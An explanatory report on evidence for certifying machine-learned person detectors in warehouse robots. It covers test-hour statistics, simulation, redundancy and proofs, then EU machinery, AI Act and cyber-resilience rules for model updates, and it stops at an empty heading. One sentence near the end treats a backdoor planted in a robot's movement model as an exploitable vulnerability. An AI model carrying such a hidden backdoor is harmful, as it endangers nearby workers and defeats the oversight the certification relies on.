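If a robot has been shown to run the same person detector that its developers tested, an assessor can use the test results to judge how often the detector will miss someone. For a protective stop at PL d, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours. This limit officially covers only random hardware failures, but it is a sensible benchmark for the detector too, because a worker suffers the same injury whether a relay sticks or the detector misses them.

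### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose the detector fails dangerously at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). For 95% confidence in a limit, the test has to be so long that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it. Testers therefore set

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

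After n hours of operation without a failure, testers can claim with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. To show a rate below one failure per million hours, they need 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year would take five years to reach that total.

| Performance level | Highest permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
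|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 18 days |
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 6 months |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 20 months |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 5 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 50 years |

A detector that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of passing, and even at a tenth of the limit the chance is only 74%. A single failure during the test raises the requirement for PL d to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly eight years.

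The limit also has to cover hardware failures. The personnel detection function on MiR's robot has a calculated failure rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour without a learned component. To show that a detector's failure rate fits within the remainder, its developers would need about 11 million failure-free hours, which would take the fleet 19 years.

### Encounters and video frames

Hours in an empty aisle hardly test a person detector, so it makes more sense to count encounters with people than hours. If the robot meets ten people an hour, one failure in a million hours is one miss in 10 million encounters. Showing a rate that low takes about 30 million encounters without a miss.

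A test site could complete the 30 million encounters faster than a warehouse. If each staged encounter takes ten seconds, ten robots running day and night would finish in about a year. But if 200 volunteers took turns, each would have to walk past a robot 150,000 times, and the testers would learn much more about encounters with those 200 people than with anyone else.

Even much weaker claims need more evidence than they seem to. In the invented safety case for the example robot, the claim was that the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 crouching people, and the evidence was 3 misses in 6,000 images. The measured rate is 1 in 2,000, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 7.75/6,000, or 1 in 774. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the claim, even if every image counts as a separate test.

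Images from one video do not count as separate tests. The scene hardly changes from one image to the next, so a detector that misses a worker in one will probably miss them in the next. A developer who filmed 100,000 ten-second encounters at 30 images a second would have 30 million images, but counting each image as a test would overstate the evidence.

Statisticians correct for this with a formula. If each encounter has m images and ρ is the correlation between the results within an encounter, the m images are worth

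m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. For 300 images and a correlation of 0.9, this is 1.1 tests. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves fewer than ten.

Robot trials have the same problem. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for factory tasks, each job starts from whatever state the previous job left behind. The paper therefore advises treating whole runs as the statistical unit, or at least accounting for the dependence between jobs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, warns that trials may also be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. A person detector's encounters in one warehouse share lamps, uniforms and often workers, so five years of data from that site would be much weaker evidence than the number of hours suggests.

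### The limits found in 1993

Researchers found the same obstacle in conventional software long before robots used trained models. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

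Testing the software, fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement still takes too long to show a low enough failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would reach the target failure rate after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

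Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so programmers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from a military-style command and control system, making the average time to failure 3.7 times longer took nearly 12 times as much running time. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

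PL d is a less extreme target than those in aviation. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate, so PL d's limit of 10⁻⁶ is moderate by their definition. A company could in principle measure a rate that low by running a large fleet for several years. But a company that wants to certify a new robot before selling any has no such fleet, so Butler and Finelli's 1993 conclusion that testing cannot feasibly establish the required rate applies almost unchanged.

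### Rigour, perfection and measured error

Engineers have drawn opposite conclusions from these limits. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looks back on the debate and describes practitioners who oppose using any failure rates for software. These practitioners argue that measuring such rates is infeasible, and that demanding them wastes money and tempts people to fool themselves. Others cite the 1993 results to defend certification by rigorous development, on the grounds that nobody can supply the failure rates.

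Littlewood and Strigini reject that defence. They find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still cannot agree on how dependable a system can be claimed to be when its developers have followed the practices recommended for a SIL. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them, so standards will probably not require it. Engineers who only follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508 does allow for measurement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends probabilistic testing and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4.

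For learned components, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* proposes making measurement central. Developers train the model, measure its error in controlled experiments and calculate an upper limit on its true error. If the limit is too high, they add data and repeat the process. The limit has the form

true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ)

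and holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The extra term f depends on the data D and on H, the range of models that training could have produced. A training method that can fit almost anything needs a larger safety margin, because a low measured error is then less informative. Engineers would feed the result into the hazard analysis in the same way as a hardware failure rate.

The proposal is more demanding than the rules for ordinary software, which its supporters see as an advantage. In 2020, however, the calculated limits were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors, so they were good enough to rank models but not to certify one.

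Repeating the process also makes it more likely that a version will pass by chance. Suppose each version of a detector has a failure rate exactly at the permitted limit and therefore has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers test 20 versions, each with fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An assessor needs to know how many versions failed before the successful one.

Rigour and failure-rate evidence support different claims. This is the best answer to developers of learned components who may call it a double standard if assessors accept rigour for firmware but demand 3 million hours for a detector. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good practice aims to avoid bugs, remove them or prove that there are none. It is therefore evidence that a program may be perfect, but little evidence of how often an imperfect one fails. Perfection is a realistic claim for the example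 robot's speed limiter. If an assessor is 99% sure that the limiter has no faults, the chance that a fault in its code causes a failure is at most 1%, however long it runs.

Nobody can make that claim for a detector with 40 known misses, so its certificate has to depend on how often it fails.

The complaint is fairer when assessors accept a large conventional program on rigour alone. A program with hundreds of thousands of lines is unlikely to be perfect, and usually nobody has measured its failure rate. But this is a reason to keep such programs out of safety functions or examine them more strictly, not to relax the requirements for detectors.

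### Robot trials so far

Published evaluations of robot models are very short by comparison. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark on real robot arms, tested seven models in just over 800 trials of 90 seconds each, about 20 hours in total. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a much longer pilot, in which Figure's humanoid moved more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours. The next table gives the strongest claim each running time could support if no dangerous failure had occurred.

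| Evidence | Running time | Best claim at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| *VLA-REPLICA*, all seven models together | 20 hours | fewer than one failure in 7 hours |
| BMW pilot | 1,250 hours | fewer than one failure in 417 hours |
| 100 robots for one year | 600,000 hours | fewer than one failure in 200,000 hours |
| PL d | 3 million hours | fewer than one failure in 1 million hours |

Most researchers run these trials to compare models, which takes far fewer trials, but they often run too few even for that. In *Physical AI*, 20 successes in 20 trials give a 95% lower limit of only 83.2% on the true success rate. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per model. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that for a task with a success rate near 90%, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±19 percentage points, and 100 trials leave about ±6. *Learning Dexterous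 Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials for each reported rate.

Success rates vary widely with the task. Figure's newer model completed 56% of its trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports a 92.1% success rate for programs that an AI model wrote in advance for eight tasks. In a pilot at Mercedes-Benz plants, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts correctly 96% of the time. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives details of the pilot. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult.

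Generalist's *GEN-1* describes one of the longest published runs, in which a robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human intervention. That supports a failure rate below about 1 in 600. The result is impressive for a trained model, but the company notes that some tasks would need higher success rates.

The models are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of benchmark tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the following three months. Better models will fail less often during a long test, but they will not shorten the test. Testing alone would take 3 million hours to show that even a perfect detector fails less than once per million hours.

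Person detectors are closer to the safety function than the models that move the arm. The best error rate that Adler and Klaes give for common classifiers is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if the example robot encountered ten people an hour, its detector would miss someone every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as PL d permits. Measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes only a few thousand independent encounters, so the main difficulty here is that the rate is too high, which more testing would not change.

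### Failing a task and causing danger

A robot's task failure rate does not measure how often it endangers people. A robot that lowers its gripper beside a carton, closes it on air and gives up has failed its task without endangering anyone. Another robot may deliver the carton on time after brushing past a worker's head at full speed.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, replayed simulated runs of 24 robot-control models and checked each run against up to eight conditions, such as no contact force above 200 newtons and no nearby object moved by more than 5 mm. Fifteen models completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one condition. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one.

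The model that completed the most tasks was not always the safest. GR00T-N1.7 completed 24.8 percentage points more of the tabletop tasks than OpenVLA-7B, but 72% of its runs met all the conditions, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

These figures are a poor measure of danger to people. Pushing a salt shaker 6 mm counts as a violation, although it hurts nobody. The simulated scenes contain no people, so none of the conditions requires the robot to keep away from them. Fan and colleagues describe their limits as stand-ins for use in a simulator, not as thresholds for certification. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a household benchmark, in which a robot can drop a knife on the floor while preparing vegetables and lose no points.

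Some developers have started to report safety separately. Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 increased the safe completion of tasks by 43% when people were nearby. An assessor would need the starting rate, because a 43% increase could be from 40% to 57% or from 60% to 86%.

If a robot has a conventional safety channel, poor results in these evaluations are a safety problem only for hazards that the channel doesn't cover. The requirement for millions of hours applies to a learned component only if the safety function depends on it.

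### Evidence from before the test

Engineers rarely know nothing about a detector before they test it. Bayesian methods let them combine what they already know with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the probability that a system runs for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

The numbers a and b describe the assessor's belief before the test. If a is 1, b works like hours the system has already run without failure. With b = 0, an assessor who has seen 3 million failure-free hours should expect a 50% chance that the system will run another 3 million without failure. If earlier evidence justified b = 2 million, 1 million new failure-free hours would be enough to support the PL d limit with 95% probability.

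The 2 million is hard to justify. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but will test for only 1,000 hours. That person has to believe almost from the start that the system has that chance, because the test adds practically no evidence.

A company's record with earlier products provides limited evidence that a new one will meet its target. If n products in a row have met their targets and the assessor has no other information, the probability that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes 18 successes to reach 95%. Each of the 18 would need its own evidence of success, and all would have to be similar to the new product. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity between programs, and trained models make this harder, since two detectors trained on the same data may miss different people.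 Two million hours of operation with last year's detector might be strong or weak evidence about the new one, depending on what the developers changed.

### Simulated encounters

A simulator can produce encounters much faster than they occur in a warehouse. At one encounter a second each, 100 computers will complete 30 million in three and a half days. Language models can also help create the scenes. Infobae reports that DeepMind used one to generate thousands of simulations from a single real scene.

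Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. For the person detector, the main doubt is whether the simulator includes everything that could cause a miss. Suppose one real encounter in 100,000 involves something the simulator never generates, such as a worker wrapped in reflective pallet film, and the detector misses the person in half of those encounters. The real miss rate is then at least 1 in 200,000, 50 times the limit of 1 in 10 million, yet the detector could still pass all 30 million simulated encounters.

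Developers can check a simulator by running the same situations in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones and looks for valid limits on the robot's real performance. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one method of pairing real and simulated trials reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if the two agree closely, but not at all if they are almost unrelated. Cutting the PL d test by a quarter would still leave 2.25 million real hours.

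Simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing that there are none. If a detector misses simulated workers behind trolleys, the developers can check this with a real trolley in the warehouse within an hour.

### Redundant detectors and their shared errors

Redundant detectors can remove the need for the long test only if they fail independently, because only then can their small failure probabilities be multiplied to give a tiny one. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions of a program that vote on each output. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system will fail about once in 93 million hours. If they do not, the probability of failure in any hour could be as high as about 1 in 100.

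In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Each version failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Using separate teams does not solve this, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two detectors never miss a person in 99% of encounters, but each misses 10% of the people in the hardest 1%. Each then has an overall miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of one in a million encounters, but the actual rate is one in 10,000, even if the detectors' errors are independent within the hard group.

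A detector and a laser scanner make a better pair because they usually fail for different reasons. Suppose the scanner misses 1 in 1,000 people, nearly all of them above or below the scanning plane. At ten encounters an hour, the robot meets a person the scanner misses once in 100 hours. The pair would then meet the PL d limit if the detector missed at most 1 in 10,000 of these people, and showing that takes 30,000 tests instead of 30 million.

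All 30,000 tests have to involve people the scanners miss, such as workers leaning over a trolley, because these people may also be the hardest for the detector to spot. Engineers can stage these encounters because they know which heights the scanners leave uncovered. Waiting for enough of them to happen in normal operation would again take 3 million hours. The result of staged tests depends on how closely the scenes match real ones and on how reliable the figure of 1 in 1,000 is.

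This calculation works only if either device can stop the robot on its own. If the detector can overrule the scanners when it identifies an object as a carton, the scanners no longer make up for its misses, and the requirement returns to 30 million encounters.

### Proofs about neural networks

Mathematical proofs could in principle replace a very large number of tests. A common property to prove is what Rueß and Burton call local resilience. A network is locally ε-resilient at an image x if its answer stays the same for every image within distance ε of x.

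One way to prove this is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.8 and 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1. A neuron that subtracts the second from the first normally gives 0.5. Its output stays between 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 under all permitted changes. If the detector reports a person whenever this output exceeds 0.2, no permitted change can make it miss the person.

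Larger networks are harder to verify because many neurons replace negative sums with zero. If a neuron's range includes both positive and negative sums, an exact proof must treat the two cases separately. Fifty such neurons can produce up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion. A faster method uses wider ranges that cover both cases, but the ranges grow from layer to layer and may become too wide to prove anything. Exact proofs are most practical for small networks and small changes, and a movement model such as π0.5 is far too large for them.

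Even a successful proof covers only images very close to one test image. A useful detector cannot be strictly resilient around every image, because a picture of an empty aisle can be turned into a picture of a worker in steps smaller than ε, and the detector's answer has to change at one of those steps. Proofs around 10,000 test images can show that slight noise will not cause a miss in those scenes. They do not establish a failure rate for the warehouse, because the next image of a worker will not be almost identical to one of those 10,000.

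Proofs are more useful for small networks whose inputs are physical measurements. For example, a learned controller for one joint might receive a position, a speed and a load. Engineers can state the safe range of each input and output in ordinary units, and a proof that the outputs stay safe over the whole input range would be strong evidence.

### The Waymo record

Driverless cars provide the largest operating record for machines that work around people and depend on learned components. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that distance would take 13.5 million hours, more than four times the total for PL d. A company with enough machines and money can therefore gather evidence on this scale.

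The record is strong evidence that a complete system with learned components can be much safer than people doing the same job, but it does not establish a rate of dangerous failures for any one component. If a car's camera misses someone, the car may still avoid a crash because another sensor detects them or because the person steps back. Waymo could also compare its cars with human drivers, whereas a warehouse arm has no human equivalent with a well-documented accident rate. Dong and colleagues had the same problem with their underwater vehicle.

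Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability in one environment cannot be predicted from tests in another. The example robot has different sensors and weights from a Waymo car, and it works within arm's reach of people who crouch, lean and carry boxes. Waymo's own record also does not cover all road conditions equally well. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November after several entered a construction closure, according to the same Fortune report, although Waymo says nobody was hurt.

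A robot maker can gather evidence the way Waymo did, although it can't reuse Waymo's result. It could install the detector on 1,000 robots and record its output while the conventional safety channel remains in full control. The fleet would complete 3 million hours in six months. Finding the detector's misses by hand would mean checking 30 million encounters, which at ten seconds each would take about 46 person-years, so the company would probably review only cases in which the detector disagrees with the scanners or with separate ceiling cameras. The detector's weights would also have to stay the same for all six months, and few AI developers go that long without updating a model.

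## What the law asks of each part, and what an update does to the certificate

A robot maker that retrains its person detector every few months has to work out each time whether the robot's certificate still applies. The EU's rules for this will change on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive. Zoder (2026), in *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230*, reports efforts by some in the industry to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027 and the assessment procedures for AI by at least 24 months. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity requirements.

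### Corrupted files and faulty control systems

Annex III of the regulation contains the technical requirements, and its section 1.1.9 covers file integrity. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that the machine's compliance depends on, and these must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence whenever someone changes its software or configuration, whether or not they had permission.

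Signed updates, secure boot and a manifest of approved files would meet much of this, for model weights as well as firmware. On the example robot, the person detector's weights belong on the list of critical data if the arm is allowed to keep moving when the detector finds nobody. The movement model's weights probably don't need to be listed, as long as the safety channel protects people from any movement the model commands. A careful manufacturer would list both anyway, because accident investigators will want to know which model was running if a falling carton hits someone.

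Section 1.2.1, on control systems, comes closer to addressing safety integrity. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function in a way that could cause a hazard. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of every version of safety software uploaded after the sale. Each entry must remain available for five years after the upload so that the authorities can check compliance.

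This section requires that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations", which is very hard for a trained model to meet. Read literally, this would rule out using any detector with known misses in a safety function. But the annex accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, in which case the machine must come as close as possible. The manufacturer of a detector that misses 40 of 10,000 people would have to rely on this exception and show that nobody could reasonably do better.

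The authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as something written in a programming language and understandable to humans, and a model's weights don't fit that definition. An inspector could obtain the code that loads the detector's images, but would learn little from it about which people the detector misses.

### Who has to call in a notified body

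For most machines, including ordinary industrial robots, the manufacturer does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. Annex I lists the exceptions, including six categories in Part A that always need a notified body. Item 5 covers safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Item 6 covers the same kind of system when a manufacturer builds it into a machine instead of selling it separately.

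The manufacturer of a Part A product can have a notified body examine one example of the design, approve the company's whole quality system, or check each machine. For a system under item 6, the notified body assesses only the learning system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A design certificate lasts at most five years.

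Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. The European Commission expects manufacturers to obtain supplementary certificates that cover only cybersecurity, AI safety or both.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A model that keeps learning while the robot works clearly has it. But most developers train a model, freeze the weights and install the same file on every robot, and lawyers and assessors disagree about whether such a model counts as self-evolving.

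Zoder, who represented Austria in drafting the old directive, concludes that items 5 and 6 do not cover fully trained AI. Launer and Karrasch, lawyers who advise machine makers, reach the same conclusion in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (2026). Both accounts fit the regulation's explanatory introduction, where recital 55 exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions".

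Intertek (2025), a testing company, takes the opposite view. In its reading, any behaviour that came from learning counts, whenever the learning took place. It expressly includes pre-trained neural networks and models that developers froze after reinforcement learning. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would gain from this reading. It also does not name the experts whose interpretations it relies on.

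Its argument is still serious. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment of self-evolving systems by their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A person detector that has stopped learning is as dependent on data and as opaque as one that is still learning. It also fits only half of the exemption in recital 55, because it can't learn any more but nobody programmed it to recognise a crouching worker.

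The annex's wording supports excluding frozen models from item 5. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, and item 5 requires both. If every trained model were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would be redundant. Annex III also mentions a machine's "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of machines that change after sale.

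The Commission has not settled the matter and is still preparing a guide to the regulation. Its expert group endorsed the cybersecurity chapter on 5 November 2026, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the drafting group had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The finished guide will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, as officials explained at the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

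For the example robot, the answer depends on what each model does and how the manufacturer sells it.

| Model on the example robot | If frozen models are excluded | If frozen models are included |
|---|---|---|
| Movement model behind a conventional safety channel | Manufacturer assesses the robot itself | The same |
| Person detector that can only slow the arm further, with no safety credit claimed for it | Manufacturer assesses the robot itself | Probably the same |
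| Built-in person detector that decides when the arm may keep moving | Manufacturer assesses the robot itself | A notified body assesses the detection system |
| The same detector, sold separately as a safety device | A notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement | A notified body |

The last row follows from Part B of Annex I, which lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Manufacturers of Part B products may assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standard under the regulation covers AI yet, so the maker of a separate learned detector would probably need a notified body on either reading.

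If frozen models are excluded, a camera company that sells the detector in its own housing would need an outside assessment, while a robot maker that builds in the same weights would not, although a worker the detector missed would be in the same danger either way. Exclusion is therefore a poor safety rule, even if it is the better reading of the text. Until the Commission or a court decides, a robot maker that relies on a frozen detector for safety would be wise to get an outside assessment. Skipping a required assessment would leave every robot it has sold without a mandatory certificate, which is worse than losing some money and time on an unnecessary one.

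Some systems fall in between. Suppose a fleet of robots collects images all week, and every Sunday a server retrains the detector and installs the new weights without anyone checking them. Each set of weights stays fixed while in use, but the fleet's behaviour evolves by itself. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that such a system isn't at least partially self-evolving.

### The 2026 amendments

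The EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems in all industries, sets requirements for high-risk AI on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It originally applied to machinery alongside the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026.

The amendment moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a law that the Commission adopts itself under powers from Parliament and the Council. Meanwhile, manufacturers may use standards written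 for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements. Few of these standards may be available at first, since the amending regulation lists delays in preparing them as one reason for the reform. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is still a draft and creates no presumption of conformity.

Industry wanted a single set of rules. Hartmut Rauen of the German machinery association VDMA argued that the AI Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the use of industrial AI. In Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, he calls for the reform to avert "burdensome double regulation". Under the old arrangement, the example robot's manufacturer would have had to show that the same person detector met two laws with different vocabularies and standards, which would have been particularly difficult for small manufacturers.

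The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the change, arguing in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The slides by Launer and Karrasch support this, as they show that a manufacturer could put everything into one set of technical documents and that the same authority would supervise compliance with both laws. The ETUC also fears that the Commission will weaken the requirements when it transfers them, and points out that a standard can't create a protection the law does not contain.

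One example is a forklift with AI-assisted emergency braking that fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only if the systems are self-evolving and work with varying levels of autonomy. If frozen models don't count as self-evolving, the forklift's manufacturer has no such duty.

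The dispute over that term also affects how much the amendment removed. Under the AI Act, a safety component in a machine counted as high-risk only if the law also required outside assessment. Even before July 2026, the AI Act's requirements would not have applied to a frozen detector that the manufacturer could assess itself. The unions could therefore gain more from a clear rule that frozen models in safety functions need outside assessment than from moving machinery back to Section A.

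The amending regulation makes the AI Act's definition of a safety component depend on the purpose the provider states, and excludes systems meant only for functions such as performance optimisation or convenience. The concern is that a supplier might describe a person detector as a way to reduce needless stops, while the warehouse relies on it to protect people. The Machinery Regulation's definition considers both a component's intended function and whether its failure could endanger people. The delegated act should keep that test.

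### When an update makes someone a new manufacturer

After a robot is on the market, the main legal question about an update is whether it is a "substantial modification". Whoever makes such a modification in the course of business takes on the duties of a manufacturer and must reassess the changed machine. Launer and Karrasch point out that the modification may also bring a robot sold under the old directive under the new regulation.

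A change must meet all of the conditions in Article 3. It must be "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". It must affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. That hazard or risk must call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The definition of a substantial modification covers an owner who attaches a longer arm more clearly than one who installs a new AI model. Suppose a warehouse retrains the person detector without the manufacturer's knowledge, and the new version misses twice as many people. The risk has increased, and the manufacturer did not plan the change. But if the best remedy is to reinstall the old weights, the robot needs no new guard, so on a literal reading the change is not substantial. Recital 26 is broader and refers to "new significant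 protective measures", which could include a software safeguard, so a court could rule either way.

An update can also have legal consequences without being a substantial modification. If a notified body has certified the design, the manufacturer must tell that body about any change that could affect compliance and get its approval. A manufacturer that learns its robots don't comply must correct, withdraw or recall them, even if the model weights that make them dangerous are the ones on the certificate.

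### A security patch for the firmware

Suppose researchers find that a malformed network message can crash the example robot's safety controller, and the maker fixes the fault in release 4.3 of the firmware.

The maker can use the links between requirements, code and tests to see what to recheck. Engineers review the changed lines, repeat the tests for the affected modules and confirm on a real robot that the scanners still trigger a stop. They also have to measure the reaction time. If the fix adds 20 milliseconds to it, someone walking at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s needs about 5 cm more separation. The random hardware failure rate should stay the same, because the hardware has not changed.

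This patch would not normally be a substantial modification, because it creates no new hazard and the maker planned for updates of this kind. Under Recital 32, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the maker foresees at the time of sale. The robot records the new version in its log, and the operator's list of approved hashes changes.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, adds pressure to move quickly. It applies in full from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since September 2026. Launer and Karrasch summarise the main duties for manufacturers as providing at least five years of security updates and telling the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw. Manufacturers must report within 24 hours and again within 72 hours, then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

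A security team wants to fix a vulnerability before someone exploits it, but a safety assessor wants time to examine each new version. A controller patched monthly would go through 60 versions during the five-year life of a certificate. If an assessor took six weeks to examine each one, the assessments would fall further behind with every patch.

Designers can avoid much of this conflict by keeping network software off the safety controller. Most security patches then go to a gateway or the main computer, and the certified firmware seldom changes. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically possible, which keeps each change small enough to review quickly. If a flaw affects the safety controller, the operator can disconnect the controller from the network until the fix has been tested.

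Manufacturers that expect frequent changes could also have a notified body approve their quality system instead of a single design. The assessor then examines how the company develops, tests and releases its software, and later checks that the company follows that process. This suits firmware well because engineers already know what a good process is, but they agree less about how a detector should be retrained.

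### New weights for the movement model

Suppose a supplier releases new model weights that let the arm pick cartons 15% faster. The conventional safety channel still limits the arm's speed and stops it when someone comes too close.

The required separation distance does not change, because the engineers calculated it from the highest speed the channel allows. They should confirm that the new release has not changed the safety settings or added a route to the motors that bypasses the channel. They also need to measure how often the robot stops for people, because a model that works closer to the aisle relies on the channel more often.

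The other tests cover hazards that the scanners cannot detect. The robot should place several hundred cartons, including heavy and damaged ones, while testers check whether it leaves any hanging over the edge of a shelf or puts solvents beside a heater. The testers should run the compressed and compiled model on the robot's own processor.

Updates to the model's weights are not substantial modifications if the manufacturer plans for them from the start. No notified body has to approve the weights, since the model does not perform a safety function. Keeping the model outside the safety channel therefore lets its developers improve it every week without reopening the channel's certificate.

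The legal position changes if new weights give the robot a new job. Suppose the warehouse installs another company's model so that the arm can open cartons with a knife. The robot maker did not plan for this use, the knife is a new hazard, and the cell probably needs a fence with a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. The warehouse has then made a substantial modification and become the manufacturer of the changed robot, even if it regards the change as a software download.

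Security duties can apply to weights too. A backdoor in the movement model looks very much like a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, since an attacker could exploit it. But removing it usually means retraining the model, so the same update may also change how the robot handles every carton. For this model, the manufacturer can install the update quickly and rely on the safety channel while it finishes the other tests.

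### New weights for the person detector

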